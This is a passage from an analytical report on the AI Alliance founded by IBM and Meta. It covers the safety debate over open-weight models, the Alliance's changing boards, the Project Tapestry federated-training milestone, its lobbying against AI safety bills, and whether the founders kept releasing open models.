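That depends on whether the public members had any power, which a list of names cannot show. When Lazzaro wrote of balance, the Alliance had no governing board. Some non-commercial members may also have had financial ties to the founders. IBM was committed to funding AI research at universities, for example, though Gil did not say which ones. Meta later sponsored a study by the Linux Foundation, another Alliance member, on the growth and economic benefits of open-source AI. ITPro reported in *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* that the study led to new accusations of open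 washing against Meta.

Public institutions on the list also risked being associated with positions they had not taken. The Alliance's lobbying made that risk more serious for CERN, which values its reputation for neutrality.

### The safety objection to open weights

The objection that nobody can recall published weights applies no matter who profits from their release. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on Llama 2, noted that early testers quickly found faults in a model that Meta could not "unrelease" or fully repair.

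The first Llama had already shown how little control a developer keeps once others have copies of its model. Meta tried to have the leaked copies removed, but within months it gave up restricting access and offered Llama 2 for download, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that had long criticised Meta, told O'Brien that it was "completely irresponsible" to release such models publicly without guardrails.

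Meta's licence prohibited harmful uses, but critics cited by Axios considered such policies insufficient against malicious users, who are unlikely to be deterred by a licence. The Alliance had no safety rules of its own at the launch and pointed to guidance from one of its members, the Partnership on AI, on releasing models.

Defenders of open release have two main replies. The first is that outsiders can find and fix faults in an open system. Widder and colleagues agreed in general, but warned that people often do not look. Their example was Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free encryption software that protected about two-thirds of the world's websites. Anyone could have read the code, but the project received about $2,000 a year in donations, and the flaw went unnoticed. AI models are even harder to check, because reading the code does not reveal how a model will behave.

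The second reply is that closed models are not safe either. Widder and colleagues asked why a powerful model should be less dangerous when Microsoft or Google rents it out, and argued that competition among a few large companies leads them to release products too early. Dimock made a similar argument after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. She suspected that commercial pressure had won, and thought that Llama, which was open to inspection, might turn out to be "the less unsafe of the two".

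These are fair criticisms of closed companies, but such companies can still withdraw a dangerous model. The safety objection also gets stronger as models become more capable, because an irreversible mistake does more harm. The benefits to researchers may easily outweigh the risk of releasing a weak model, but the case for release is much harder to make if the model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Even for such models, AI experts were split over a ban in a poll cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*.

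The objection applies to only part of the Alliance's planned work. Benchmarks, teaching materials and software for AI chips do not require anyone to publish a powerful model, so an institution such as CERN could support that work and still oppose releasing the most capable models.

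## Who has run the Alliance and what it has produced

When the AI Alliance launched in 2023, critics had to guess how IBM and Meta would use it. By late 2026 the Alliance had announced boards, started projects and lobbied governments, and both founders had released several more generations of models. This record tests the criticism better than the launch did.

### Boards and committees

At the launch, the founders promised a governing board, but they took about eighteen months to announce one. The AI Alliance (2025) said on 20 June that it had incorporated as two American non-profits, each with its own board. One is a research and education lab, a 501(c)(3) under US tax law, and the other is a technology and advocacy association, a 501(c)(6).

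A 501(c)(3) works for charitable, educational or scientific purposes. Donations to it are usually tax-deductible, and the law limits how much it may lobby. A 501(c)(6) is a trade body that can lobby freely. The AI Alliance says the 501(c)(6) "promotes our common business interests".

The split could suit public institutions, because a university or laboratory can join the research lab, now called the AI Alliance Community, without joining the association that lobbies. But the two bodies are still closely linked. After a webinar in July 2026, the AI Alliance said that the association could also raise money for open-source projects such as Project Tapestry, the Community's largest undertaking.

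IBM's Anthony Annunziata was to co-chair both boards with a representative of Meta. The other directors came from the AI and software companies Aitomatic and ServiceNow, the data company BrightQuery, the non-profit web archive Common Crawl, and MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The boards changed several times over the next year and a half.

| Date | Research lab, later the Community | Association |
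|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Annunziata, Greg Lindahl (Common Crawl), Jose Plehn (BrightQuery), Rebecca Weiss (MLCommons), unnamed representatives of Meta and ETH Zurich | Annunziata, Sean Hughes (ServiceNow), Christopher Nguyen (Aitomatic), an unnamed representative of Meta |
| April 2026 | Annunziata, Lindahl, Plehn, Weiss; Meta and ETH Zurich still to name someone | Annunziata, Hughes, Nguyen; Meta still to name someone |
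| June 2026 | Annunziata, Lindahl, Nguyen, Plehn, Weiss | Annunziata, Nguyen, Plehn |
| August 2026 | Annunziata, Yann LeCun, Lindahl, Nguyen, Plehn, Weiss | Annunziata |
| November 2026 | LeCun, Lindahl, Nguyen, Plehn, Weiss | No names listed |

Meta appears never to have filled its seats. In April 2026, ten months after the incorporation, the AI Alliance still marked them "To be announced". By June it had removed them from its list, along with the seat for ETH Zurich. LeCun later joined the Community's board, but by then he had left Meta and co-founded the start-up AMI Labs.

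IBM had much more influence. In August the AI Alliance listed Annunziata as chairman of the Community's board and as the only member of the trade association's board. A single director would be odd for a trade association, so that list may have been incomplete. By late November it no longer listed him on either board. The Alliance does not seem to have announced his departure, and the omission could be a mistake on the website.

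IBM also supplies some of the people who run the Alliance day to day. Agata Ferretti, who leads its work in Europe, is based at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich. Dean Wampler, the head of technology, worked for IBM as of May 2026.

Public institutions made up a large share of the Alliance's founding members, but none of the named directors on its boards came from CERN or another government research body. The Alliance set aside only one seat for a university, ETH Zurich.

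They may have more say on the program steering committee, which advises on the strategy and progress of projects. Its 20 members represent companies, governments, universities and non-profits. The Alliance has named only Hughes and Nguyen, who both work for companies, so it is not known whether CERN has a seat.

Companies can also pay for influence. The AI Alliance offers a seat on the program steering committee to "anchor" members of the association, who join by invitation and pay $75,000 a year. Under a newer set of membership tiers, the top tier includes a seat on a policy steering committee, and the second tier includes a vote for that committee. On its page on GitHub, a website for sharing code, the AI Alliance describes its Community as working for everyone, not only "those who can pay to have a seat at the table".

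### How many members it has

The Alliance grew from 57 organisations in December 2023 to just over 120 when SISSA joined and more than 180 in June 2025. The AI Alliance (2026) counted more than 200 that April. *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, Stony Brook University's invitation to the July webinar, puts membership at 205 organisations in 29 countries, working on more than 30 projects.

It is hard to tell from these figures how many members are active. The Community expects every member to contribute to at least one project or working group, but the Alliance does not publish a list of who has done so. It also does not distinguish the association's paying members from the rest.

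### What the members have built

The Alliance owns and manages its "Core" projects, while a member organisation owns and manages each "Supported" project with help from others. The count of more than 30 projects therefore includes work that belongs to individual members. One example in the Alliance's *Open Agent Hub* is Context Forge, software developed by IBM that connects AI agents to the tools they use.

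Some of the work is also older than the Alliance. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* lists BigCode, a project to build models for writing code, as one of five examples of open models that the Alliance promotes. ServiceNow and Hugging Face started BigCode in 2022. The Alliance's founders had said they would "start or enhance" projects, so including BigCode is fair, but doing so makes the Alliance's own contribution harder to measure.

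Project Tapestry is clearly the Alliance's own project, and its most ambitious. Its goal is a shared AI model, better than any other, that organisations around the world train together without handing over their data. Countries and companies could then adapt the model and own the result. The Alliance announced that LeCun would guide the science and Nguyen would be chief architect.

Each participant receives a base model and trains its copy on data that stay on its own computers, then sends back the changes in the model's weights. The project merges these changes into the base model and sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats.

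According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the project reached its first milestone on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models while exchanging only weights. The participants were BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian effort to build language models; Monash University in Australia; Stony Brook University in New York; Aitomatic; and Flower Labs, a company that specialises in this kind of training.

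The results were mixed. Merging the sites' weights half as often, with the same total training, made the model about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. But training continued when a site lost its connection. In a separate test, further training on material from a particular culture changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

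Keeping the data in place also does not guarantee privacy, since changes in a model's weights can reveal something about the training data. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* has a provisional working group to study such leaks, according to its technical website.

The Alliance deserves credit for reporting what went wrong, but the milestone was an experiment that did not produce a finished model for others to use. The Alliance planned a small model, trained from scratch, for the end of 2026. An attempt to match the best models would start in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project had enough money, data and computing power. The Alliance was trying to raise more than $100 million across its two non-profits and 10,000 GPU-years of computing (one GPU-year is the use of one AI chip for a year).

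Tapestry does not look like a project for the founders' benefit. The Alliance names neither IBM nor Meta as a member of the consortium, though IBM staff helped to plan the work. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, an account of a meeting in Paris in May 2026, thanks 46 people for taking part in person or online. Three worked for IBM and one for its subsidiary Red Hat. None came from Meta or CERN, but Argonne National Laboratory, an American public research centre, sent someone.

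At that meeting Nguyen argued for a principle he called "anti-capture", which meant that participants should not lose what they had helped to build "because somebody changed their business model". He wanted to build this protection into the technology instead of relying on promises. People who depended on Meta's models had good reason to share the concern, though he did not name a company.

The Open Trusted Data Initiative is more modest and closer to what most members could use. It catalogues datasets with clear licences and documented origins, so that developers know what they may train on. The AI Alliance names eleven contributing members, with more to come. Nine are companies, including IBM, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Sony; the others are Common Crawl and Cornell University. Neither Meta nor CERN is on the list.

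Members have also made specialised models. Aitomatic led several members in building SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry. The AI Alliance has other open models for shipping, materials and geospatial science. These might be useful examples for an institution like CERN, but none is for particle physics.

Much of the Alliance's software is free for anyone to use and change, often under the Apache licence, but few people seem to have noticed it. In March 2026 its GitHub account had 50 collections of code. It gave most prominence to a tool for building a chatbot that answers questions about a website. That tool had 78 stars, which are roughly bookmarks from other users, while popular AI projects have tens of thousands.

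### What it asked governments for

The Alliance has been most consistent in its lobbying. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful AI models. Among other things, NIST recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model and monitor its use. The Alliance objected that this was "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models", since nobody centrally controls such a model after its release.

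That is true, but critics see it as the main danger of releasing weights. The Alliance responded by asking NIST to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can do with existing technology. This test is sensible for weak models, but it gives less support to releasing highly capable ones.

The Alliance also wanted NIST to put less responsibility on a model's original developer and more on the companies that adapt and use it. It reasoned that a developer cannot foresee every use, and that summarizing restaurant menus carries different risks from summarizing terrorist threats. The change would also have reduced the responsibility of large developers such as Meta and IBM, and could have shifted it to smaller companies, as Zeerak Talat had warned about the European exemption.

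In March 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI plan. It asked federal agencies to favour open models where feasible and opposed export controls on them. It also supported a permanent national programme to give researchers computing power and data, which would help universities more than IBM or Meta.

The Alliance had planned to define "open", but in the submission it called adopting a formal definition of open-source AI "premature", five months after the Open Source Initiative had published one. For its own purposes, the Alliance called a model "open" if its weights were public under a permissive licence that allowed research and commercial use, even if the developer did not publish the training data or code. This was much closer to Meta's practice than to the Initiative's definition, though Llama's restrictive licence arguably met even this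 standard only in part.

Parts of the submission were also awkward for members outside the United States, such as CERN, whose strategy favours European competitiveness. The Alliance called for policies to help American companies compete and for diplomacy to align global AI policies with "US best practices".

Both of these submissions contain a note that they are "not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization", and no individual members signed the one on the national plan. The Alliance was less careful in a statement supporting a veto of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, where it wrote "We, members of the AI Alliance, share these concerns". It signed only with its own name, but a reader could easily have taken "members" to include CERN.

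On 10 June 2025, shortly before it announced its incorporation, the AI Alliance (2025) used the association's name to oppose New York's RAISE Act, another AI safety bill. It wrote as "representatives of the open source AI community", including academic experts and non-profits. Lobbying through a separate association should make it clearer whom the Alliance represents, but the association still advertises more than 200 member organisations, although members of the free Community do not have to join it.

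### Whether the founders stayed open

IBM and Meta have moved in different directions since the launch. Since 2024, IBM has released its Granite language models under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use, change and sell them, whatever the size of their business. IBM has not published all the training data, but its terms are more open than those for Meta's Llama models, and they suit IBM's business of selling AI to companies.

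Meta continued to release Llama's weights through Llama 4 in April 2025, and kept the restriction on the largest companies. But in April 2026, the same month the Alliance launched Tapestry, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without releasing the weights. It said it hoped to open later versions.

Muse Spark supports some critics' view that Meta favoured openness only while it was good for business. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it, but they could not count on being able to download Meta's next model. Meta broke no commitment to the Alliance, because membership never required companies to release their models.

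Meta still argues publicly for open models. It signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter to American policymakers. Rigsby's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* reports that IBM signed too. Rigsby counted 25 companies and Cybersecurity Dive counted 76, probably because more had signed by the time it reported. Three days after the letter, 37 companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, another group with a similar mission. Meta and IBM therefore no longer need the AI Alliance to argue for open models to American policymakers.

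Meta is still a member of the Alliance, as far as is known. The association advertised it as one in July 2026, directly after IBM, and Meta employees are among the named co-leads of the education working group. But Meta has no known representative on either board and no visible part in Tapestry or the data initiative. If the Alliance still serves one of its founders, that founder is much more likely to be IBM.
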